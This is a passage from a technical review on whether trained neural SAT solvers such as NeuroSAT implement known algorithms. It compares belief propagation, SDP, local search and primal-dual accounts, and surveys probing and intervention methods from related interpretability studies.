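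The theorem applies to a training loss equal to the average error plus a small penalty for each nonzero weight. If the network's loss on a few well-chosen small graphs is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then its outputs match $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size, up to a relative error proportional to $\epsilon$. The penalty per weight must be small enough, and $\epsilon$ must be smaller than that penalty.

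The argument starts by counting the nonzero weights a network needs to run Bellman-Ford. For instance, a network with two layers, each containing two-layer functions, needs ten to run two steps. Nerem and colleagues show that no network can fit the training graphs with fewer nonzero weights than Bellman-Ford needs. A network close to the lowest loss must therefore have exactly this number, which leaves so little freedom that each effective step can only scale distances and edge lengths before taking the minimum. The training graphs then force the scaling factors close to the right values.

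This shows that a network with a low enough loss implements the algorithm. It doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach such a loss, but one can train a network and check the loss afterwards. Nerem and colleagues did this with a practical substitute for the penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and report that the trained network met the theorem's conditions. Its test error was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. When they applied each network three times in a row, to imitate six steps, on graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it. The two networks had the same architecture and training examples but learned noticeably different procedures, and only the sparse one came close to Bellman-Ford.

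NeuroSAT's training lacks most of what makes this proof possible. The shortest-path network was trained to reproduce the output of Bellman-Ford, with a loss that rewarded the simplest way of doing so, while NeuroSAT was trained on yes/no labels that any correct solver would produce. The shortest-path network can also fit its targets perfectly, because Bellman-Ford is fast and exact. A SAT network has to approximate (unless P = NP), so a similar proof would have to show that the best imperfect procedure is a particular approximation algorithm. Whether that is true would depend heavily on the distribution of training formulas.

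### Interpretations of an architecture and of its weights

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, name the two kinds of claim this work can support. A generic algorithmic interpretation applies to an architecture whatever its weights are, while a specific one explains which algorithm a particular set of weights carries out. Researchers often build an architecture around an algorithm and then train it freely, and this training can destroy the specific interpretation while leaving the generic one in place. Zhang and colleagues call this the algorithmic alignment gap.

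OptGNN and the network in *NSNet* both fit this description. Whatever their weights, OptGNN combines vectors with gradients and the *NSNet* network passes messages in BP's pattern. But after training, OptGNN need not take gradient steps, and the *NSNet* network need not compute probabilities. A generic interpretation can still be informative. For example, BPNN has the same fixed points as BP for every allowed setting of its weights.

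To keep the network interpretable as a specific algorithm, Zhang and colleagues set the initial weights $\Theta_0$ so that it runs that algorithm exactly. They then fine-tune it with a penalty $\lambda\|\Theta-\Theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from $\Theta_0$. They tested this on classifying image textures, starting from the scattering transform, a fixed procedure that summarises an image by its patterns at different scales and orientations. With very little training data, the fine-tuned network was more accurate than both the unchanged algorithm and the same network trained from random weights. Its filters still looked like those of the original transform. On the dataset that least resembled textures, a different design became more accurate than the fine-tuned network as the training data increased.

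They also prove that if the weights stay within a distance $R$ of their starting values, the gap between training and test error is at most roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt M$ for $M$ training examples. The proof assumes that small changes to the weights have little effect on the outputs. The bound covers only errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the network still runs the original algorithm.

Distance between weights is an imperfect measure of distance between algorithms. In the simplest network that Nerem and colleagues study, multiplying the weights before the minimum by ten and dividing the one after it by ten changes the weights a lot but leaves the Bellman-Ford step the same. Conversely, the effect of a small change to a weight that the network uses in every round could add up. The method is most convincing when one also inspects the fine-tuned parts, as Zhang and colleagues did with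 the filters.

Saying that NeuroSAT passes messages between literals and clauses, as survey propagation does between variables and clauses, is a generic interpretation. It is equally true of NeuroUNSAT, which has the same architecture but learned to spot small contradictions. It also can't explain why two copies of Mojžíšek and colleagues' assignment network, trained on formulas of different sizes, performed so differently on large formulas.

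The claim that NeuroSAT runs an SDP solver or BP is a specific interpretation based on indirect evidence from its embeddings and outputs. That evidence doesn't identify which weights set the step size or estimate a marginal. NeuroSAT was also trained from random weights, so there is no initial algorithm to compare the trained network against to measure how far training moved it.

One could create such a starting point by setting the weights of a NeuroSAT-like network so that it takes gradient steps on a continuous version of MaxSAT. One could then fine-tune it on SAT/UNSAT labels, with different penalties on the distance from those initial weights. If it reached NeuroSAT's 85% accuracy while its updates remained recognisable gradient steps, that would show that a network of this kind can solve the task with a slightly adjusted version of the known algorithm, but not that training from random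 weights finds such an algorithm. If the updates had to change beyond recognition to reach that accuracy, it would be less plausible that NeuroSAT learned plain gradient steps.

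## Could a different algorithm explain the same behaviour?

Several methods besides belief propagation (BP) and semidefinite programming (SDP) start with a poor assignment and gradually improve it. Local search flips variables, and gradient descent can work on a non-convex version of MaxSAT. Primal-dual methods also adjust how much each clause counts. Any of these might describe NeuroSAT at least as well as BP or SDP does.

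### Greedy local search

GSAT, the simplest local search for satisfiability, starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips whichever variable leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied, breaking ties at random. In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) compared this procedure with several graph neural networks, including one copy of NeuroSAT trained on SAT/UNSAT labels and another trained to output assignments. They extracted an assignment after every round, then counted the unsatisfied clauses and the variables that had changed since the previous round.

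All the networks changed many variables in the early rounds, and the number of unsatisfied clauses fell sharply. Later they changed few variables or none. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks learn something like greedy local search. They also note that, unlike GSAT, the networks change many variables at once, and that they can settle on an assignment that leaves clauses unsatisfied and then have trouble moving away from it.

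Part of the early movement in the label-trained network may come from the measurement. Clustering its literals gives two opposite assignments, and the comparison used the better one in each round. If the other one becomes better in the next round, every variable that stayed in its cluster counts as flipped.

The benchmark also compared NeuroSAT with the local search solver Sparrow. With 32 flips, Sparrow solved 56.0% of satisfiable SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables and 1.6% of those with 40 to 200. The assignment-trained NeuroSAT solved 79.8% and 37.3% in 32 rounds. A NeuroSAT round can change every variable, while a flip changes only one, so these results don't show that NeuroSAT has a better search rule. A random assignment to 120 variables differs from a given solution in about 60 places, so 32 flips can't reach that solution. Without the flip limit, Sparrow solved every satisfiable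 formula in the benchmark.

GSAT would also be awkward to implement exactly in NeuroSAT's architecture. GSAT compares all the variables in the formula before each flip, whereas a message-passing round gives each literal information only from its own clauses and its negation. A parallel version, in which every variable with a good score flips at once, would suit the architecture better, but it can fail on a formula as simple as $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$. If both variables are false, flipping just one would satisfy the formula, but the parallel version flips both. That violates the second clause, and the next round flips them back. To settle as they do, the networks need some way to change variables by different amounts or at different times.

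The best local searches use randomness to escape bad assignments. The one that Skenderi and colleagues tested picks a random unsatisfied clause, then a random variable in it to flip. It accepts the flip if the number of unsatisfied clauses doesn't rise, and with probability $\eta^{\Delta}$ if the number would rise by $\Delta$, where $\eta$ is 0.37 for clauses with three literals. NeuroSAT has no such randomness once it has its starting vectors, so greedy search is the more natural comparison for a single run.

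### Evidence against backtracking

Li and colleagues tested whether the networks search like a backtracking solver. They ran such a solver on each formula, then gave the formula up to 1,000 extra clauses that the solver had learned from contradictions. These clauses follow logically from the original formula, so they don't change its solutions, but they let a backtracking solver finish within a few steps.

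NeuroSAT trained on ordinary formulas classified 78.0% of SR formulas with 40 to 200 variables correctly. With the learned clauses added, it reached only 84.6%, although the formulas had become nearly trivial for backtracking. A copy trained on formulas that already contained learned clauses reached 100%. (The caption of the published table assigns the last two figures the other way round, but the accompanying text supports this reading.)

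The gap between 84.6% and 100% suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach the network to use learned clauses as a backtracking solver would. However, the added clauses also make the formulas less like those used in training. On random formulas with three literals per clause, the assignment-trained NeuroSAT solved 41.6% without the added clauses and 16.5% with them, probably because it had been trained only on clauses of that length. The perfect score isn't evidence of backtracking either, because the learned clauses of an unsatisfiable formula may contain a short contradiction that a network could learn to spot.

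Li and colleagues also tried to teach the networks this information directly by pretraining them to give a formula and its extended version similar representations. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every test. This fits the earlier argument that a network with a fixed graph has difficulty imitating a solver that keeps adding clauses.

### Descent on a non-convex objective

FourierSAT is a hand-built example of continuous descent, which follows the gradient of the clause polynomials described earlier. Kyrillidis and colleagues report that it gets stuck in local minima and relies heavily on random restarts. They also say it has difficulty with long clauses that few assignments satisfy, because the objective becomes less smooth.

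Continuous descent and GSAT are more closely related than they look. Let $E$ be the independent-rounding loss (the expected number of unsatisfied clauses), with $p_i$ again the probability that variable $i$ is true. Since $E$ is linear in each $p_i$,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial p_i}=E\big|_{p_i=1}-E\big|_{p_i=0}$$

At a true/false assignment, the right-hand side equals the change in the number of unsatisfied clauses when variable $i$ goes from false to true. GSAT ranks its flips by the same quantity, but it flips one variable at a time, while descent moves every variable part of the way, in proportion to its score. The network's similarity to GSAT in the benchmark is therefore equally good evidence for descent, and its simultaneous changes to variables favour descent.

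An experiment by Mojžíšek and colleagues also suggests that the networks use more than the current assignment. They built a diffusion version of their network, which starts from a noisy assignment, improves it with rounds of message passing, and then repeats the process from a new assignment based on the result. Each repetition replaces the variables' vectors with true/false values. If the network used only the assignment, as GSAT does, how often this happens shouldn't matter much.

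On SR(100), with about 300 rounds in total, the network was considerably more accurate when it ran fewer, longer stages. It was right on 68.7% of formulas with 15 stages of 20 rounds and on 76.7% with 7 stages of 42. If half of the formulas are satisfiable, this corresponds to solving about 37% and 53% of the satisfiable ones. The vectors apparently accumulate useful information beyond the current truth values. Some of the loss in accuracy with shorter stages could come from the noise that the diffusion procedure adds between stages, so a cleaner test would round the vectors without adding noise.

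One weakness of plain descent as an explanation is that NeuroSAT solves many more formulas than Hůla and colleagues' direct optimisation did. A trained network could use a better form of descent, such as descent with momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of the previous one. NeuroSAT's LSTMs carry information between rounds, so they could store that direction. They could also learn step sizes that suit the training formulas. But each addition makes "gradient descent" a less specific claim.

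### A primal-dual method

Mojžíšek and colleagues propose that one could derive the network's equations from a primal-dual method, which would alternate between updating the variables and updating weights on the constraints. They leave the derivation to future work, and no one appears to have published it since.

Let $F_c(p)$ be the probability that independent rounding makes every literal in clause $c$ false. Each clause gets a weight $\lambda_c$, which starts at 1. The two updates are

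$$p_i\leftarrow p_i-\eta\sum_c\lambda_c\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial p_i},\qquad \lambda_c\leftarrow\lambda_c+\sigma F_c(p)$$

Here $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are step sizes, and any $p_i$ that leaves the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearest endpoint. The probabilities are the primal variables and the weights are the dual variables. The longer a clause stays unsatisfied, the larger its weight becomes.

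This can free the method from assignments that trap plain descent. In the earlier formula that requires $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be equal and contains $x_1\lor x_2$, plain descent gets stuck with all three variables false. In the primal-dual method, the weight of the one unsatisfied clause, $x_1\lor x_2$, grows every round while the other weights stay at 1. Once it exceeds 2, satisfying that clause outweighs violating two others, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ start moving towards true. If the other weights are still close to 1, $x_3$ follows when $p_1+p_2$ passes 1, and the method reaches the solution.

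Unlike the other accounts, the proposal offers a possible reason why NeuroSAT keeps a state for every clause from round to round: the state could store a clause weight. Plain descent wouldn't need this state, because it could recompute a clause's message from its current literals. NeuroSAT also updates clauses before literals in each round, which matches the order of updates in a primal-dual method.

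But the simple method can't settle on an assignment that leaves clauses unsatisfied, because it stops only when no weight changes, which requires every $F_c$ to be zero. The networks in the benchmark did settle on such assignments. A modified method could too if its weights had an upper limit. Mojžíšek and colleagues rescale all their networks' vectors to length 1 after every round, so a weight stored as a vector's length couldn't grow. Their proposal also leaves open how to measure distance between points and which "proximal operators" to use to correct a point after each gradient step. With so much freedom, one could probably fit equations of this form to many networks, so the derivation would need to predict something new.

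### Why the published curves fit all of these methods

Hůla and colleagues describe the message-passing rounds as steps on an implicit energy function that should rise with the number of unsatisfied clauses. This description fits every method above. A random assignment leaves many clauses unsatisfied, so almost any sensible rule makes fast progress at first. Later, most changes that help one clause harm another, so progress slows. The falling gap shows this pattern, and the rising SDP objective largely follows from it once the literals separate into true and false.

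Gains from restarts are equally common. If one run solves a given formula with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $r$ independent runs solves it is $1-(1-s)^r$, whatever algorithm the runs use. Mojžíšek and colleagues raised their network's accuracy on SR(40) from 84% with one run of 25 rounds to 93% with five runs of 125 rounds each. FourierSAT and WalkSAT also benefit from restarts. Restarts can help any method whose outcome depends on the starting point, so the gain doesn't distinguish among the non-convex methods.

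The methods also react similarly to a single clause. As before, let $\delta$ be the estimated probability that all the other literals in a clause are false. In BP, the clause changes the log-odds of the remaining literal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $-\ln(1-\delta)$. In descent on $E$, it pushes the literal's probability up in proportion to $\delta$. These two functions are almost equal when $\delta$ is small (0.29 and 0.25 at $\delta=0.25$) and differ greatly only when the other literals are almost certainly all false. At $\delta=0.99$, the BP value is 4.6, while the descent value is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. In the primal-dual method, the push is $\lambda_c\delta$, so it also depends on how long the clause has been violated or close to it. GSAT counts the clause only if all the other literals are actually false.

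Comparing the methods on average formulas therefore hides most of their differences. A more informative test would be to look at clauses close to failing, and at whether a clause unsatisfied for ten rounds has a stronger effect than one that has just become unsatisfied.

### Predictions that separate the candidates

The following predictions are deductions from how the textbook algorithms work, not published results.

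| | BP | SDP ascent | Greedy local search | Primal-dual descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many short loops in the graph | Estimates become wrong or don't settle | No particular effect | No particular effect | No particular effect |
| Many solutions | Free variables stay between true and false | Vectors can stay spread out | Ends at one assignment | Ends at one solution |
| Different starting points | Usually the same estimates, if they settle | Same objective value, given enough dimensions | Different assignments, some worse than others | Different solutions, but no rest at a failed assignment |
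| Movement per round | All estimates change, and violations may rise | All vectors turn a little, and the objective rises | One variable flips | All variables move, and violations may rise as weights grow |
| Close to the satisfiability threshold | Messages stop converging | Vectors settle, but rounding may leave clauses unsatisfied | Stops with a few clauses unsatisfied | Keeps moving without settling |

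Descent on a non-convex objective makes the same predictions as greedy local search, except that all variables move gradually in each round.

The evidence in the rows on solutions, starting points and movement fits this kind of descent better than it fits the four methods in the table. On solved formulas, each of NeuroSAT's literals ends up near one truth value even when other solutions exist. Different starting points lead to different assignments, some of which fail, and many variables change at once.

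The evidence near the threshold also fits descent. Skenderi and colleagues note that greedy and gradient-descent-like methods may fail even before the solutions break up into clusters. With four literals per clause, NeuroSAT does fail before that point. Simulated annealing, which accepts some harmful flips at first and fewer as it goes on, can solve harder formulas, up to about 9.5 clauses per variable. On the formulas that each method failed to solve, NeuroSAT left an average of 0.28% of clauses unsatisfied, compared with 0.27% for simulated annealing. A label-trained copy might fail at a different point.

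No one has properly tested the prediction about loops. Small random formulas have more short loops than large ones, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of loops, because size and resemblance to the network's training data also vary. A fair test would keep the numbers of variables and clauses fixed and rearrange which variables share clauses, so that some formulas have many short loops and others few. It would also need to include other solvers, to check that the rearrangement hadn't simply made the formulas harder.

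The best match may also vary between copies of the network. Li and colleagues trained assignment networks on formulas that encode graph problems, such as finding a group of connected nodes, and found that these networks did poorly on other kinds of formula. The researchers suspect that the networks exploit features of the graphs instead of learning a general strategy. Networks trained on small SR formulas did much better on other kinds of formula.

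### How researchers separated rival algorithms for linear regression

Researchers have had a similar debate about transformers that learn linear regression. The network receives a series of examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a new input $x$, and has to predict the matching $y$. In each series $y=w\cdot x$, possibly with noise, and the hidden vector $w$ differs between series. The network's weights stay fixed, so it has to work out $w$ or something equivalent while processing its input.

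In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues proved in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that transformers can run gradient descent on this problem, and can also compute ridge regression, an exact formula that penalises large values of $w$. When they compared trained networks with these methods on the same inputs, the best match depended on the depth of the network and the amount of noise in the data. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a simplified attention layer perform one gradient step. Trained layers closely matched this construction, but deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent.

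All these methods approach similar answers, so the final predictions of an accurate network can't distinguish them well. Fu and colleagues instead looked at how fast the predictions improved from layer to layer, in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. The rival to gradient descent was an iterative form of Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of the matrix $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$:

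$$M\leftarrow 2M-MSM$$

Gradient descent and Newton's method are easy to tell apart on ill-conditioned data, where the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is much larger than the smallest. Suppose the ratio is 100. In the slowest direction, a gradient step with a standard step size multiplies the error by 0.99, so reducing it to 1% takes about 460 steps. A Newton step squares the relative error, so going from 0.99 to 0.01 takes only nine steps.

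Fu and colleagues found that the networks improved at a rate similar to that of Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. The networks also performed well on ill-conditioned data, where gradient descent converges slowly. These results are strong evidence that these networks don't implement plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence that they implement Newton's method, because another method with the same rate would pass the same test.

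In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected to extending the gradient-descent account to ordinary language models, because the supporting studies used hand-built weights or networks trained specifically on regression problems. In their experiments with language models, learning from examples in the input and learning by gradient descent had different effects on the outputs and differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. The same caution applies to SAT, where much of the round-by-round evidence comes from networks trained to output assignments.

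A SAT experiment could borrow the idea of comparing rates. Consider a chain of $n$ variables with the clauses

$$x_1,\quad \neg x_1\lor x_2,\quad \neg x_2\lor x_3,\quad\dots,\quad \neg x_{n-1}\lor x_n$$

The first clause forces $x_1$ to be true, which forces $x_2$ to be true, and so on. The graph has no loops, and BP passes this information along by one variable per round, so it needs about $n$ rounds. In the SDP relaxation, the terms with the truth vector cancel for every variable inside the chain, and the gradient for $\mathbf y_i$ is $\tfrac14(\mathbf y_{i-1}+\mathbf y_{i+1})$. Each vector therefore moves towards the average of its two neighbours. Information diffuses along the chain, so the number of gradient steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as $n^2$. Greedy local search can fail to make any progress. If the chain begins with true variables and ends with false ones, exactly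 one clause is unsatisfied, and moving the boundary by one variable usually leaves one clause unsatisfied.

One could run NeuroSAT on chains of different lengths and measure how many rounds its literals take to reach their final positions. If doubling the length doubled the number of rounds, that would count against plain SDP ascent, and if it quadrupled the number, that would count against BP. Chains look nothing like SR formulas, so the network might fail on them. Hiding the chains inside larger random formulas would reduce this problem, provided the extra clauses didn't determine the chain's variables in some other way.

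## How can a claimed match be tested inside the network?

Even if NeuroSAT moved information along a chain at exactly BP's speed, it could be running another algorithm with the same speed. More specific evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers can read an algorithm's intermediate quantities with a probe, then change them with an intervention. Nobody appears to have done both with NeuroSAT for a named algorithm. Researchers have done parts of this with transformers on problems where the ideal algorithm is known, and one group has analyzed the internals of a transformer trained on a small satisfiability problem.

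### Belief propagation on trees of symbols

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences for which BP is exact. Each sequence grows from one of four possible root symbols. The root produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and the fourth generation is the sequence of 16 symbols that the network receives. A table gives the probability $M_{abc}$ that symbol $a$ produces the pair $(b,c)$. No pair has two possible parents, so anyone who knows the table can work back from a complete sequence to the root.

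BP estimates each hidden symbol from the two below it:

$$\nu_{\text{parent}}(a)\propto\sum_{b,c}M_{abc}\,\nu_{\text{left}}(b)\,\nu_{\text{right}}(c)$$

Here $\nu$ is the estimated probability of each symbol, given the part of the sequence below it. A second pass, down from the root, gives the exact probabilities for a symbol missing from the sequence.

One network learned to name the root and another to fill in a missing symbol. Both approached BP's accuracy, but any good method would, because BP is optimal here. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore also tested the networks where BP makes avoidable mistakes. They generated sequences without the upper levels of the tree, so that blocks of symbols depended on each other only through the root. Each kind of sequence has its own version of BP. When they tested a network on a kind of sequence it had not trained on, its accuracy equalled that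 of the BP version for its training data, even though that version was no longer the best for the test.

The networks' probabilities also matched BP's closely, although the training labels contained only the correct symbol. Garnier-Brun and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the networks carry out exact inference. However, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at the exact probabilities, so a close match on sequences like the training data mainly shows that training succeeded. The match on uniformly random sequences was looser but still strong, and it is more informative because training did not optimize for it.

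The attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other position. In a four-layer network trained to fill in missing symbols from full trees, successive layers combined longer and longer blocks, as BP does on its way up the tree. In networks trained on trees without their upper levels, the blocks were only as long as the range of the remaining correlations.

Probes gave similar results. Each probe was a small network with 64 hidden units, trained on 16,384 labeled sequences to predict a position's parent, grandparent or a more distant ancestor from the embedding at that position. Probes on the first layer did well only on parents, and probes on each later layer could identify one more generation. This pattern suggests that the probes weren't working out the ancestors by themselves, because then they should have done equally well on every layer. The same order appeared,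 with some loss of accuracy, when the probes were trained on only the first and last positions and tested on all the others.

The network's representations match the order of the steps in belief propagation (BP) well, but they haven't yet been shown to match its probabilities. In a complete sequence, the visible symbols determine every ancestor, so a parser that never handles probabilities would pass the same test. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also constructed weights that run BP in four layers, without a separate downward pass. The construction needs 28 dimensions, while the network has 128, and they say it doesn't exactly explain the trained network. A three-layer network identified the root about as well as the four-layer one, so that task doesn't require one layer per generation. They made no interventions on the network.

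### Reading beliefs from activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for probabilities directly. Their sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a belief state $\eta$, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After token $x$, the new belief state is

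$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. On a chain of hidden states, this is BP's forward pass.

One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the pattern gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A second 1 must be the random bit that follows the fixed 1, so the observer then knows the position. If the second token is 0, two positions remain equally likely, and the next token has an even chance of being 0 or 1, just as at the start. The observer's belief about the position has changed since the start, but the prediction for the next token has not.

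Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs in a trained transformer by recording its activations for every possible input and using linear regression to map them to the ideal belief states. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal pattern within a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer.

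A regression with many inputs can fit a pattern by accident. Shai and colleagues therefore also fitted theirs on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also appeared gradually during training.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test: its next-token probabilities largely determine the belief state, so any network that predicts well would contain most of the information needed to recover it. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, has distinct belief states that give the same next-token prediction. For this process, distances between the network's representations agreed well with distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) and poorly with distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The last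 layer did not contain the full belief states, and the regression found them only when it used all the layers together.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) added two controls. The first applied the same regression to networks with random weights. The fit was poor, which rules out the possibility that the architecture and the regression produce the pattern without training. The second used a simpler model that predicts from only the last three tokens. If the networks had merely memorised short contexts, their activations should match this model's belief states. For three processes, the angles between belief states read from the networks agreed with the true ones, with $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00. For the simpler model's belief states, $R^2$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.88.

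Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network all gave nearly the same geometry, which Riechers and colleagues take as a sign that the result is universal. A recurrent network can update its belief token by token, as the formula does. But a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so on long sequences it has to combine the evidence in some other way. The regression therefore shows that a network represents what an ideal observer would believe, but not how the network calculates it.

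### Readable quantities that have no effect

A network may also ignore a quantity that one can read from it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the original Mess3 transformer. They used the directions found by the regression to shift the activations to a new belief state, then checked whether the network's predictions changed accordingly. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a method that learns directions purely by making interventions succeed:

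| Method | Error when reading the belief state | Error in predictions after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions learned from interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the belief state far more precisely than the other methods, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the predictions. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

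$$w=\frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

In this formula, cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out sequences would not have exposed the problem, because the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate on them than the ridge probe.

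They recommend choosing $\lambda$ by its effect in interventions. A probe chosen this way came within 29 degrees of the directions learned from interventions, while the ordinary probe was almost 90 degrees away. Results were similar for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, although even the best directions there only about halved the error.

Other interventions on belief states have succeeded. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on sequences from two processes that respond to each other. They replaced the network's belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence and left the other belief unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. They also report that such edits did not work well for some processes. *Large Language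 Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes similar edits in the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The model's predictions shifted towards the inserted belief, while inserting random beliefs caused no such shift.

What an intervention can show also depends on where it is made. Emneby and colleagues changed the Mess3 network at its last normalisation step, after which little more than the output layer remains. Their result shows that the output depends on the belief state at that point. To test whether the network also updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, one would have to change an earlier belief and follow it through later updates. This is easier in NeuroSAT, because one can edit its embeddings after any round and watch the same update rule act on them.

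### A transformer that solves 2-SAT by trying assignments

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a two-block transformer that decides whether a formula is satisfiable. Each input is a formula, written as text, with ten two-literal clauses and up to five variables. After training on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, the network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

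In the first block, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and the first literal, which collects the clause in one place. The second block contains 34 neurons that affect the answer, all pushing it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that are true under particular assignments, for example with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$ true and the other two variables false. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues conclude that the network parses the clauses and then tries the possible assignments, which number only 32 for five variables.

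They require such an interpretation to meet four conditions, which they call axioms. Suppose that the network and the interpretation consist of the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the interpretation's symbols (here, clauses or true/false values), and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom has to hold for all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs:

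1. Prefix equivalence: after running both from the start to any step, the translated activations equal the interpretation's symbols.
2. Component equivalence: the same holds for each step on its own, when the interpretation starts from the network's translated activations at the previous step.
3. Prefix replaceability: the network gives the same answer if the interpretation runs all the steps up to some point and the network finishes from the translated result.
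4. Component replaceability: the network gives the same answer if the interpretation replaces a single step.

The first and third axioms are necessary because small errors in single steps can add up over a whole run. The second and fourth help to locate an error. Interchange interventions compare only final outputs, while the first two axioms also compare intermediate states.

Palumbo and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ on 80,000 test formulas and reported upper confidence bounds. They tried two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on that neuron's list. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

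| Part of the network | Symbols differ from the network's | Answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, described by decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, described by simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The parser had no mismatches in 80,000 formulas, which gives the bound of 0.004%. The neurons matched less well, though a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a mismatch. The replacement figures for the neurons also depend on the value given to active neurons. Palumbo and colleagues used 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for being active. Without this boost, the answer changed for 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. The interpretation leaves out the strength of a neuron's response, which evidently matters.

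Even so, this is much stronger evidence than exists for any algorithm in NeuroSAT. The algorithm found here, trying every assignment, doesn't resemble BP or SDP. It also isn't the efficient textbook method for 2-SAT, which follows chains of forced values. NeuroSAT can't be trying every assignment, because 40 variables have far too many. A finding about one SAT network therefore may not apply to another. Architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because the formulas in this study were also far smaller.

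### More than one explanation can pass

The two descriptions of the neurons are rival explanations. The simple lists predict the final answer slightly better, but the decision trees predict the neurons much better. Someone who tested only the output would therefore prefer the lists, even though they fit the inside of the network less well. In a more extreme case, two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly on Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network.

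One reply is that a test can be useful without singling out one algorithm. An intervention for which BP and SDP predict different results is enough to choose between them. If BP's prediction fails under every reasonable mapping, BP is ruled out, even if many other algorithms remain possible. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, and a claim that NeuroSAT runs BP would have to mean that BP did better than a stated list of rivals.

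Restricting the mapping to linear functions guards against the arbitrary matches that Sutter and colleagues proved possible, but the Mess3 results show that a linear probe can still mislead. The result also depends on how the values are compared. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. For one step, the error bound was 0.03% when they treated values with the same later effects as equal, and 100% when they rounded the values to one decimal place. A reasonable precaution is to fix the mapping and the comparison method on one set of inputs, then test them on another.

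The interpretation of that addition network is essentially the Clock procedure mentioned earlier. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, combines them to represent the sum, and picks the answer that fits best at five frequencies. The axioms can confirm the Clock in one network, but that result doesn't carry over to other networks, which may have learned the Pizza procedure instead. A practical solution is to train many copies and report in how many of them an interpretation passes.

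### A protocol for NeuroSAT

Hůla and colleagues write that more research is needed on how to interpret NeuroSAT's messages and its LSTMs' updates. The following protocol is a new proposal based on the methods above, and nobody has yet carried it out. It uses Hůla and colleagues' simplified network, in which literals send their embeddings directly as messages, so editing an embedding also edits the message.

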